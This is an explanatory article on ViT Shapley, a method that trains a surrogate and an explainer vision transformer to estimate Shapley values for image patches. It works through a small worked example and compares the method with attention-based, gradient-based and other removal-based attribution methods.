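# ViT Shapley: Estimating Shapley Values for Vision Transformers with a Trained Model

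## What a Shapley value says about an image patch

ViT Shapley shows which parts of an image influence the prediction of a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT is an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and relates them through an operation called attention. ViT Shapley gives each patch a score for each class, which is positive if the patch raises the probability of that class and negative if it lowers it. The scores are estimates of Shapley values, which come from a rule for dividing credit among the members of a team, published by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley in 1953.

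Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) of the University of Washington described the method in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. Ian Covert and Chanwoo Kim contributed equally. Covert and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, where it was marked a "top 25% paper". One of their test cases is a classifier that labels bone X-rays normal or abnormal. A doctor reading such a label has good reason to ask whether it was based on the bone or on something else in the picture.

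### From patches to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, already standard for text, to images by using image patches in place of words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour channels, each patch is a list of 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns this list into a vector, the patch's token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The model also puts one extra token, the class token, at the start of the sequence.

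The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the common ViT-Base size. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small fully connected network, which works on each token separately. In the attention step every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares queries with keys to get a table of weights,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(QK^\top/\sqrt{h}\right),$$

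where $h$ is the length of a key. Row $i$ of the table holds the weights that token $i$ gives to all tokens; they are positive and sum to one. Token $i$ receives the sum of all value vectors under these weights, and the layer adds the result to what the token already held, a shortcut known as a residual connection. ViT-Base runs twelve such tables, or heads, side by side in each layer. After the last layer a classifier takes the class token alone and turns it into a probability for each class.

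### Three ways to score a patch

Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by its influence on a prediction. Those for vision transformers fall into three families.

Attention-based methods take the scores from the weight tables. The simplest uses the last layer's weights from the class token to each patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout for text models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Rollout traces attention through all the layers back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer, averages the resulting table with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the tables of all layers together.

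Gradient-based methods work backwards through the network using derivatives or rules modelled on them. GradCAM weights the activations of one internal layer by the gradient of the class score. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the prediction and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adapts LRP to attention layers and skip connections while keeping the total relevance constant.

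ViT Shapley belongs to the family of removal-based methods, which hide patches and measure the change in the output. Leave-one-out, another method in this family, removes a single patch and records the drop in probability. RISE hides many random sets of patches and scores each patch by the average prediction when that patch was visible.

### Why not simply look at the attention?

Attention weights require no extra computation and look like a map of importance, but Covert and colleagues object that attention is "only one component in a sequence of nonlinear operations". A large weight on a token matters little if the token's value vector is small or if later layers discard its contribution. Also, after a few layers a token no longer stands for its own patch, because it has absorbed information from all the others. This problem motivated rollout.

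Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text transformer that had to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. The last layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word, while rollout reached 0.71. Rollout's correlation with input gradients was 0.54 on the same model but only 0.13 on DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that they tested on sentiment. They advise caution because the method makes simplifying assumptions.

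The best-known criticism of attention as an explanation also concerns text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took a recurrent network that had classed a film review as negative and found a very different set of attention weights, focused on other words, that left the output at 0.01. On a large set of film reviews, the correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was about 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent part with one that processes each word separately, which suggests that mixing between positions causes much of the mismatch. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and came to the milder conclusion that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator.

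How much of this applies to images is less clear than the citations suggest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter had replied that the negative results do not rule out attention as an explanation. But a vision transformer does mix its tokens in every layer, so the mechanism behind the failures is present. A recent review, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), likewise argues that a plain attention map from a ViT is not automatically an explanation, because evidence flows through tokens, heads and residual connections.

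Two further limits are clear without an experiment. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a patch that counts against a class. Rollout also produces the same map for an image whatever class the user asks about. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) concedes this second limit but defends rollout as a close readout of how the network routes information. That description is fair, but a user who asks which patches drove a prediction wants to know what would have happened without them.

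Covert and colleagues start from that second question. Their premise is that transformers are "no different from any other architecture", so methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs should work on them too. Such methods reveal nothing about the model's inner workings, but their scores have a definition that does not depend on the architecture, and anyone can check them by removing patches.

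### Three choices behind every removal method

ViT Shapley builds on *Explaining by Removing*, in which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods differ in just three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the results for each feature. Leave-one-out and RISE, for instance, can both set the missing pixels to zero and track the predicted probability, in which case they differ only in how they summarise the results.

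ViT Shapley hides patches from the attention layers of a fine-tuned copy of the classifier (the surrogate), tracks the probability of a class, and summarises each patch's effect on that probability with Shapley values. It helps to judge these three choices separately, because an estimate can match the true Shapley values to many decimal places and still mislead if the model's predictions on images with missing patches make no sense. The chart of methods in *Explaining by Removing* has no entry that pairs a surrogate with Shapley values, although its text credits an earlier paper by Frye and colleagues with the idea.

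### The formula

Call the set of visible patches $s$, and let the value function $v(s)$ be the predicted probability of the class of interest when only those patches are visible. With $d$ patches in all, the Shapley value of patch $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{s\,:\,i\notin s}\binom{d-1}{|s|}^{-1}\Big(v(s\cup\{i\}) - v(s)\Big).$$

The final bracket is the change in probability when patch $i$ joins the set $s$. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size that $i$ could join, so dividing by it gives an average for each size. The factor $1/d$ then averages over the $d$ possible sizes, from $0$ to $d-1$. Equivalently, one can reveal the patches one at a time in random order, record how much the probability changes when patch $i$ appears, and average over all orders.

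The Shapley value is the only scoring rule that has all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the scores sum to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, the difference between the prediction with every patch and the prediction with none. Symmetry means that two patches get the same score if they make the same difference when added to any set of other patches. The null player property means that a patch that never changes the prediction scores zero. Linearity means that if two value functions are added together, each patch's scores add too.

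A patch's Shapley values across all classes sum to zero. This follows from linearity, because the class probabilities sum to one whichever patches are visible, so no patch can change their total. A patch with a positive score for "dog" must therefore have a negative score for at least one other class.

### An example with three patches

Suppose a picture of a dog has only three patches: head, body and grass. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 with nothing visible. The head alone raises it to 0.6, the body alone to 0.4, and the head and body together to 0.7. Adding the grass never changes the probability.

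The head adds 0.5 when it joins the empty set. It adds 0.3 when it joins the body alone and 0.5 when it joins the grass alone, an average of 0.4. It adds 0.3 when it joins both. The head's Shapley value is the mean of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the body and 0 for the grass. The three Shapley values sum to 0.6, the difference between the output with all three patches (0.7) and with none (0.1).

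Other summaries of the same eight predictions come out differently:

| Patch | Added alone | Leave-one-out | RISE | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Body | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.65 | 0.6 |

Leave-one-out undercounts the head and body because they are partly redundant, and removing one leaves the other to support much of the prediction. Adding each patch alone counts the overlap twice. RISE ranks the patches correctly but gives the grass 0.45 because it averages the predictions made with the grass visible and never subtracts those made without it.

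The redundancy problem gets worse with real patches, because each of the 196 covers about half a per cent of the picture and its neighbours often show more of the same object. In the extreme case, the head or the body alone gives 0.7, the same as both together. Leave-one-out then assigns zero to both, while Shapley values assign 0.3 to each.

Averaging also hides differences in how the model uses the image. Head and body would again get 0.3 each if neither did anything alone and only the pair raised the probability to 0.7, or if each added 0.3 regardless of the other. Leave-one-out would distinguish the three cases, scoring each part 0 in the earlier case, 0.6 when only the pair has an effect, and 0.3 when each adds 0.3 regardless of the other. In the first two cases, however, its scores would not divide the prediction among the patches.

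Efficiency is also open to dispute as a reason to prefer Shapley values. The Banzhaf value, a related rule from the study of voting, weights all sets equally and replaces efficiency with a condition on how credit behaves when two players merge. *Explaining by Removing* acknowledges that the better choice may depend on the use. The two rules agree in the dog example, but they can differ with 196 patches. Nearly all sets of patches then contain between 75 and 120 of them, so a Banzhaf value measures a patch's effect on an image that is about half visible. A Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight, so nearly empty and nearly complete images count as much as half-visible ones.

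### Two obstacles

Eight predictions were enough for the dog. For a real vision transformer, neither the predictions nor their number is so easy to handle.

The predictions are a problem because $v(s)$ requires a sensible probability for any selection of patches, while ordinary training shows a ViT only whole images. Its output for twenty scattered patches may reflect how strange the input is more than what those patches contain. This is hard to avoid because every set size gets equal weight, so very sparse images count as much as nearly full ones.

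An image of 196 patches has $2^{196}$ subsets of patches, or about $10^{59}$, which is too many to evaluate. shapiq's *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a tutorial for a software package that computes Shapley values, uses a 3 by 3 grid of patches instead. That leaves 512 subsets, and the tutorial still estimates the values from 50 evaluations. A grid this coarse gives little information about where in the image the evidence lies.

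*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2022) had already avoided a fresh calculation for each image by training a second network to output Shapley values in a single pass. The team, from New York University and the University of Washington, included Covert and Lee, who also worked on *ViT Shapley*. The approach is a form of amortization, in which most of the computation happens once, during training, and each explanation then requires very little. After about two and a half hours of training on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, FastSHAP explained 1,000 images in under three seconds.

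Jethani and colleagues checked the accuracy of FastSHAP's estimates on tabular data with 12 to 96 features, where the predictors were neural networks or decision trees and reference Shapley values were feasible to compute. They judged such a reference infeasible for images and used indirect tests instead. Removing the regions that FastSHAP ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as removing GradCAM's top-ranked regions on Imagenette, and clearly more on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The image classifiers were all ResNet-50s, convolutional networks that have no patch tokens and no attention between them. ViT Shapley also uses a trained explainer, but it first needs a way for a vision transformer to handle a missing patch.

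## Removing patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer can process an image with patches left out, because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so removing part of an image requires putting something else in its place, such as a black square.

### Masking the attention scores

Each attention step turns a row of scores into weights with the softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. To remove a patch, Covert and colleagues set its score to minus infinity in every row before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so no token gives the patch any weight. In symbols,

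$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top - (1-S)\cdot\infty}{\sqrt{h}}\right),$$

where every row of $S$ is the same list, with a one for each visible token and a zero for each removed one. In code, a large negative number stands in for minus infinity.

For example, a row might have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the weights in the first line below. The other two lines show two ways of removing the second token.

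| Treatment of the second token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Score set to minus infinity before the softmax | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | 1 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0.665 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.755 |

Masking before the softmax gives exactly the weights the row would have if the second token did not exist. Zeroing its weight after the softmax leaves a quarter of the total unassigned, which shrinks the row's weighted sum of value vectors. Removing more patches shrinks the sum further.

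If a patch's pixels are blacked out, the model still turns the black square into a token with a position. Other tokens still attend to it and take in its value vector, so the classifier processes the square as image content.

The mask has to apply in every layer because a removed token still holds the content of its patch, and a single unmasked layer could pass that content to the class token. Attention is the only part of a layer that mixes tokens, so with the mask in place the prediction is the same as if the model had run on the visible tokens alone. Covert and colleagues mask tokens instead of deleting them so that every image in a batch has the same number of tokens.

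### Training a copy to handle the gaps

Clean removal does not guarantee a sensible prediction, because the classifier has still trained only on whole images. The surrogate is meant to fix this. It starts as a copy of the classifier $f$, and fine-tuning turns it into a model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_s)\big)\Big],$$

where $x_s$ stands for the visible patches of image $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\|g)=\sum_y f_y\log(f_y/g_y)$, measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero only when they agree. At each step the original classifies the whole image, the surrogate classifies a random selection of its patches, and the update moves the surrogate's output towards the original's. The loss uses no labels. Covert and colleagues ran this for 50 passes through the training data,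 against 25 for the original classifier.

ViT Shapley first draws the number of visible patches, with every number from 0 to 196 equally likely, and then picks that many patches at random. If it tossed a coin for each patch instead, the surrogate would be trained on almost no images with few visible patches.

It is possible to say exactly what a perfect surrogate would output. Fix the visible patches and consider all the images that contain them. The original gives each of these completions its own probabilities, but the surrogate has to give one answer for all of them. The divergence splits into $\sum_y f_y\log f_y$, which the surrogate cannot affect, and $-\sum_y f_y\log g_y$. The second part is linear in $f$, so averaging it over the completions simply replaces $f$ with its average. The result is smallest when $g$ equals that average:

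$$g^*(x_s)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid x_s\big].$$

Suppose the visible patches show only some fur. If the original model would give "dog" a probability of 0.9 for 70% of the possible completions of the image and 0.2 for the other 30%, the best surrogate outputs 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. With every patch visible, this surrogate outputs the original model's own prediction, and with none visible, it outputs the original model's average prediction over all images. The Shapley values for an image add up to the difference between these two outputs.

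A trained surrogate only approximates this ideal. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) introduced the surrogate in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, using a squared-error loss that has the same optimum. They could check the approximation on one dataset, which recorded people's drug use in ten yes-or-no features, few enough to compute the conditional averages directly. The lowest achievable error was 0.0436. The surrogate had an error of 0.0441, while replacing missing features with values from random other people gave 0.0634. Nobody can repeat this check on photographs, because hardly any two share the same patches.

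A developer can avoid the surrogate by hiding random patches while training the classifier itself, with the usual loss on the true labels. The optimal classifier then predicts the probability of each class given the visible patches, so it can serve directly as the value function. Covert and colleagues also tried this and got similar results in their comparison of explanation methods, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier trained without masking.

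### The removal experiment

To find the best removal mechanism, Covert and colleagues deleted random patches from images and measured the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the prediction for the full image. They used ViT-Base classifiers on Imagenette, the MURA bone X-rays, and Oxford-IIIT Pets, which has 37 classes.

Five mechanisms used the original classifier unchanged: attention masking, zeroing the attention weights after the softmax, setting the patch's pixels to zero, setting its token to zero, and pasting in random patches from the dataset. Two more used fine-tuned copies of the classifier, one trained with attention masking and one with zeroed pixels.

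Most of the seven methods did well with less than 25% of the patches missing, especially on Imagenette, where the objects are large. When more patches were removed, the predictions of the five models without fine-tuning drifted from the full-image prediction. The two fine-tuned models were best at every level of removal and performed about equally, so fine-tuning matters more than the masking. A model trained on zeroed patches can apparently learn to treat them as missing, even though they still receive attention.

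The divergence favours the fine-tuned copies because their training minimised it. Accuracy against the true labels is a more independent check, and it showed a similar pattern. Even a perfect surrogate would not bring the divergence to zero, because its prediction must differ from the full-image prediction when the missing patches held evidence that the visible ones lack.

Much of the weight in a Shapley value falls in the range where the untuned classifiers fail, because three-quarters of it goes to sets with more than a quarter of the patches missing.

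### Is fine-tuning always necessary?

An earlier paper by Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, had reached a different conclusion. They studied missingness bias, which occurs when a classifier responds more to the holes in an image than to what remains. When they blacked out a random half of the patches in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. When they instead dropped the corresponding tokens from a small vision transformer, ViT-S, it mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. Blacking out pixels harmed ViT-S's predictions less than it harmed the ResNet's, but more than dropping tokens did.

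The bias can make an explanation useless. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which switches image regions on and off at random and fits a linear model to the predictions. On the ResNet, removing the regions LIME ranked highest changed the predicted class no faster than removing regions in random order. On the ViT-S with dropped tokens, LIME's ranking was clearly better than a random one.

They then retrained both networks with half the patches missing. This fixed the ResNet, consistent with the finding that zeroed patches don't harm a model trained on them. The ViT-S hardly changed, so Jain and colleagues concluded that vision transformers don't need retraining. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also says that discarding tokens avoids missingness bias, and illustrates this with example images.

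Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Jain and colleagues mainly tracked whether the top class changed and, if so, how related the new one was. A classifier can keep its top class while that class's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.6, and such a fall affects Shapley values. But the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict, because Covert and colleagues found that accuracy also suffered without fine-tuning. Their models were larger and distinguished 2 to 37 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. Neither team ran the other's setup, so it is unclear how much these differences matter. For a new classifier, plotting how far its predictions diverge as patches are removed would be more reliable than assuming either result applies.

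*Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (TIS), by Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, drops tokens from standard models just before the first layer, without fine-tuning. It builds 1,024 masks from the model's internal activations, each keeping 98 of the 196 tokens, and scores a patch by the average class probability over the masks that keep it. The method resembles RISE, with better-chosen masks and cleaner removal.

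The insertion and deletion tests add or delete patches from most to least important and average the class probability, so high scores are better for insertion and low scores for deletion. On 5,000 ImageNet images and a ViT-Base, with missing pixels replaced by their mean value, TIS scored 0.52 on insertion and 0.10 on deletion, while RISE scored 0.46 and 0.16. An untuned transformer can therefore rank patches usefully. But TIS always keeps exactly half the tokens, and a bias that affects all its masks equally does not necessarily change the ranking. Shapley values depend on the size of the differences between predictions, across patch sets of all sizes, so they require the model's predictions to be much more accurate.

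### Does the explanation describe the right model?

In *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, Fan, Yang and Ma (2026) object that in ViT Shapley "the explainer ultimately interprets the surrogate model" and not the model a user wants to understand. Jain and colleagues had already warned that findings about a retrained model might not hold for the original, and gave this as a reason to avoid retraining where possible.

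The objection is correct, since every $v(s)$ comes from the surrogate, but how much it matters depends on how good the surrogate is. The surrogate is trained to match the original classifier's output, including its mistakes, so a perfect surrogate computes a quantity defined by the original classifier and the distribution of images. If the original confuses two breeds of dog, a perfect surrogate confuses them too. The surrogate is therefore a closer stand-in for the original than a second classifier trained on the true labels would be.

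A user can partly test the surrogate by giving it and the original model whole images and comparing the outputs, which should match. There is no such test for partial images, so a surrogate could match the original on every whole image and still estimate the averages badly when most patches are missing. The drug-use result is encouraging, but it involved only ten binary features, and the images here have 196 patches.

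Using the original classifier on masked images explains the right network, but largely its behaviour on inputs it was never trained to handle. Fan and colleagues avoid both problems by training one model to classify images and estimate Shapley values together, with masked images in the training. That suits a developer who is free to replace the classifier, but a hospital that wants to know why its existing X-ray model flagged a patient last week would again get an explanation of a substitute model.

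### Credit for patches the model does not use

Even with a perfect surrogate, the conditional average can give credit to an input that the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates this with a model that has two binary inputs and returns the first, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. Suppose each input is 1 half the time, the two agree in 90% of cases, and both are 1 in the case at hand. With neither input visible, the expected output is 0.5. Revealing only the first input raises it to 1. Revealing only the second raises it to 0.9, because the first then has a 90% chance of being 1. The Shapley values are therefore 0.3 for the first input and 0.2 for the second.

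This is consistent with the null player property, because revealing the second input changes the value function. For example, a classifier might rely only on a dog's head. A surrogate that receives only the body can still give "dog" a high probability, because images that show such a body usually show a dog's head too. The body then gets credit from all the sets in which the head is hidden.

The main alternative is an interventional value function, which fills in the hidden features with values drawn independently of the visible ones. In the example, it gives the second input exactly zero. Researchers have disagreed about the two approaches for years. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that the interventional version tests models on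 combinations of features that never occur.

Frye and colleagues argue most fully for conditional Shapley values. They built an outlier detector for data with 20 features that normally agree. In the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest, so a correct explanation had to rank those five highest. Interventional Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds when it had more, because replacing removed features with unrelated values itself created outliers. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often.

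Their other main example is harder to judge. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it to stop responding to changes in a person's recorded sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its interventional score for sex fell to zero, but its conditional score barely changed. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional values can hide a bias. The zero score could also be considered correct, since the network no longer uses that input. The disagreement is over whether a model depends on a feature when it gets the same information from other inputs.

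Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They ranked a loan applicant's features by each kind of value and reset them to the average in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which nearly follows from the definitions for a linear model like theirs. They also simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional values found more of the 40. Conditional values share credit among correlated genes, which helps a biologist looking for candidate genes even if the model uses only one of them.

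Chen and colleagues nevertheless call being true to the model "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI". Su-In Lee is an author of both that paper and ViT Shapley, which uses the conditional approach. Images give a reason for the switch, because an interventional value function would surround a dog's head with patches of fish, churches and petrol pumps, and a classifier's output for such a collage is poor evidence of how it handles real pictures. Pasting in random patches was one of the mechanisms that diverged in the removal experiment, although that experiment used a metric on which the conditional average gets the best possible score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes a compromise, which computes the interventional quantity but only over realistic completions.

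A high score from ViT Shapley therefore means that a patch helps predict the classifier's output, but the classifier does not necessarily use that patch. If a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray gets a high score, the classifier may be relying on the label, or the label may tend to appear alongside the fractures that the classifier detects in the bone. One can check this directly by masking the label's patches and running the original classifier, which usually still works well with so few patches missing. If the predicted probability drops, the classifier was probably using the label, but it may be using the label even if the probability stays the same, because other patches may supply the same evidence.

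## Training a second model to output Shapley values

The surrogate gives a usable $v(s)$ for any set of patches, but there are about $10^{59}$ sets, too many to evaluate. ViT Shapley therefore trains a second vision transformer, the explainer, which takes a whole image and outputs an estimated Shapley value for every patch and every class in one pass.

Covert and colleagues train the second model on individual predictions of the surrogate. They don't train it on thousands of images labeled with their true Shapley values, because computing those values is the problem the model is meant to solve. Their approach works because of a result that Charnes and others published in 1988. Each patch gets a score, and the scores must sum to $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$. The predicted effect of showing any set of patches is the sum of the scores of the patches in that set. Under a particular weighting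 of the sets, the scores with the smallest squared error are the Shapley values.

KernelSHAP, a standard estimator, applies this result to one image at a time by sampling many sets and solving a regression. ViT Shapley, like FastSHAP before it, turns the same squared error into a training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\Big(v_{xy}(s)-v_{xy}(\text{none})-\sum_{i\in s}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

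Here $v_{xy}$ is the surrogate's value function for image $x$ and class $y$, and $\phi_i(x,y;\theta)$ is the score that an explainer with parameters $\theta$ gives to patch $i$.

### One training step

Take the dog picture from earlier, where the true Shapley values are 0.4 for the head, 0.2 for the body and 0 for the grass. Suppose the explainer, which always receives the whole image, outputs 0.35, 0.35 and 0.05. These raw scores sum to 0.75, but the three patches together raise the probability by only 0.6. The explainer's last operation therefore shifts all scores equally:

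$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i+\frac{v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})-\sum_j\phi_j}{d}.$$

Each patch's score drops by 0.05, to 0.3, 0.3 and 0. This is the smallest change that produces the right total. Even a badly trained explainer therefore satisfies efficiency, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

Next, the training code draws a random set of patches, say the head alone. The surrogate's probability for "dog" rises by 0.5, but the explainer's score for the head is 0.3, so the squared error is 0.04. The update reduces this error by adjusting the explainer's parameters to raise the head's score. One set is not enough to determine the head's Shapley value, but over many sets the updates push the scores towards the values with the lowest average error. In practice, each update uses 64 images with 32 sets each and covers all classes at once.

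### Which sets to draw

The probability of drawing a particular set of $k$ patches is proportional to $(k-1)!\,(d-k-1)!$. The empty and full sets are never drawn because the shift already makes the scores fit them. With 196 patches, about half of all draws show fewer than ten patches or hide fewer than ten, and only about a fifth show between a quarter and three-quarters of the image.

A quarter of the patch sets used to train the explainer have fewer than ten visible patches. Such images make up only about 5% of the surrogate's training, because it draws every number of patches equally often. The explainer therefore relies heavily on predictions for images that the surrogate had little training on.

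The training code also pairs every set with its complement, the patches that the set leaves out. To see why this helps, call the errors on the two sets $e$ and $e'$. Their squares satisfy

$$e^2+e'^2=\tfrac12(e+e')^2+\tfrac12(e-e')^2.$$

The sum $e+e'$ includes every patch's score exactly once, and the shift has fixed that total, so the explainer cannot change the first term. It learns only from the second, which compares the difference between the two predictions with the difference between the two summed scores. In the dog example, the head alone gives 0.6 and the body with the grass gives 0.4. The difference, 0.2, matches the difference between their true scores, which are 0.4 for the head and 0.2 for the body and grass together. The other two pairs also match, so training would not change the scores of an explainer that already outputs the true values. Without pairing, a draw of the head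 alone would push the head's score from 0.4 towards 0.5.

In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved the general version. Shapley values depend only on half the difference between the value of each set and that of its complement, and paired sampling separates this part from the rest. They note that pairing may not help, since a fixed budget then covers half as many independent sets, but it always helped in their experiments.

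### The network and its cost

The explainer is a ViT-Base in which one extra attention block and three fully connected layers replace the classification layer. These added layers turn each patch's token into one score per class. Covert and colleagues got the best results by starting from the surrogate's weights and training all of them. They trained for 100 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out images. Training took about 19 hours for Imagenette and 60 hours for MURA on two GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards, one for the surrogate and one for the explainer.

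On Imagenette, the chosen design had a test loss of 4.318. Freezing the pretrained layers gave 4.339, training the transformer from scratch gave 4.341, and using a U-Net, a convolutional network, gave 4.338. These losses are about half a per cent higher, but the gaps could be large relative to the part of the loss that training can remove, since even perfect Shapley values would leave some loss.

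### From loss to error

The main theoretical result in the ViT Shapley paper, Theorem 1, links the loss to the distance between estimated and true Shapley values:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_{\text{explainer}}-\phi_{\text{true}}\|_2\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*)}.$$

$\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss at the true Shapley values, and $H_{d-1}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}$ is a harmonic number. For 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is about 5.85, so the error is at most 3.42 times the square root of the excess loss.

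The dog example is small enough to check this by hand. With three patches, the six sets that are neither empty nor full are equally likely. The table compares the true values (0.4, 0.2, 0) with the guess from the training step (0.3, 0.3, 0).

| Visible patches | Rise in probability | Sum of true values | Squared error | Sum of guesses | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
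| Body | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head and body | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Head and grass | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Body and grass | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mean | | | 0.0067 | | 0.0133 |

The loss is nonzero even at the true values because the head and body overlap, and a sum of scores cannot express that overlap. Here $H_2=1.5$, so the bound is $\sqrt{3\times0.0067}=0.141$. The guess is off by 0.1 for both the head and the body, so its distance from the true values is $\sqrt{0.01+0.01}=0.141$.

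The match is no coincidence. Theorem 1 states an inequality, but for a single image and class the relation is exact. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the explainer's error on patch $i$. Both sets of scores have the same total, so the errors sum to zero. Moving from the true values to the explainer's changes the loss by a term linear in $\varepsilon$ and a quadratic one. The linear term is zero because the true values minimise the loss among all scores with that total. The quadratic term is the average of $(\sum_{i\in s}\varepsilon_i)^2$ over the random sets. If $b$ is the probability that a set contains a given patch and $c$ the probability that it contains two given patches, this average is

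$$b\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2+c\sum_{i\ne j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j=(b-c)\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2,$$

because errors that sum to zero satisfy $\sum_{i\ne j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j=-\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2$. The proof of the theorem already contains the value $b-c=1/(2H_{d-1})$. The squared error for one image and class is therefore exactly $2H_{d-1}$ times its excess loss.

The number $b-c$ is the probability that a set shows one given patch and hides another. It is a third in the dog example and about 8.5% with 196 patches. If the explainer has moved credit from one patch to another, only sets that show one of the two and hide the other can reveal the mistake.

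The two sides of the theorem's inequality differ only in how they average the error over inputs. The left-hand side is the mean error, and the right-hand side is the root mean square error. If the errors on two images are 0.1 and 0.3, the mean is 0.2 and the root mean square is 0.224.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows $\mathcal{L}^*$ for a real classifier. A loss of 0.0133 means an error of 0.141 if $\mathcal{L}^*$ is 0.0067, but no error if $\mathcal{L}^*$ is 0.0133. The theorem therefore justifies the training, since driving the loss to its minimum drives the error to zero, but it doesn't establish how accurate a finished explainer is. Held-out loss is still a sound basis for choosing an architecture, because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the same for any two explainers evaluated with the same surrogate and images. The difference between their losses, multiplied by 11.7, is the difference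 between their mean squared errors.

### How close the estimates come

To measure the error directly, Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on the surrogate for 100 Imagenette images until it passed a convergence test, and used the results as the true values. The explainer's scores correlated with these values at nearly 0.8 for the image's true class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. The original KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model evaluations per image to reach the same accuracy, and the version with paired sampling needed about 40,000.

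That saves a lot of computation, but the estimates are still rough. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation in the true scores unexplained. The paper describes heat maps from the two methods as "nearly identical", which is generous for that correlation. The explainer is better suited to finding the important regions of an image than to comparing two patches with similar scores.

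The remaining error also affects the insertion and deletion tests:

| Imagenette | Target insertion (higher is better) | Target deletion (lower is better) | Non-target insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.093 |
| Converged KernelSHAP | 0.990 | 0.589 | 0.158 |

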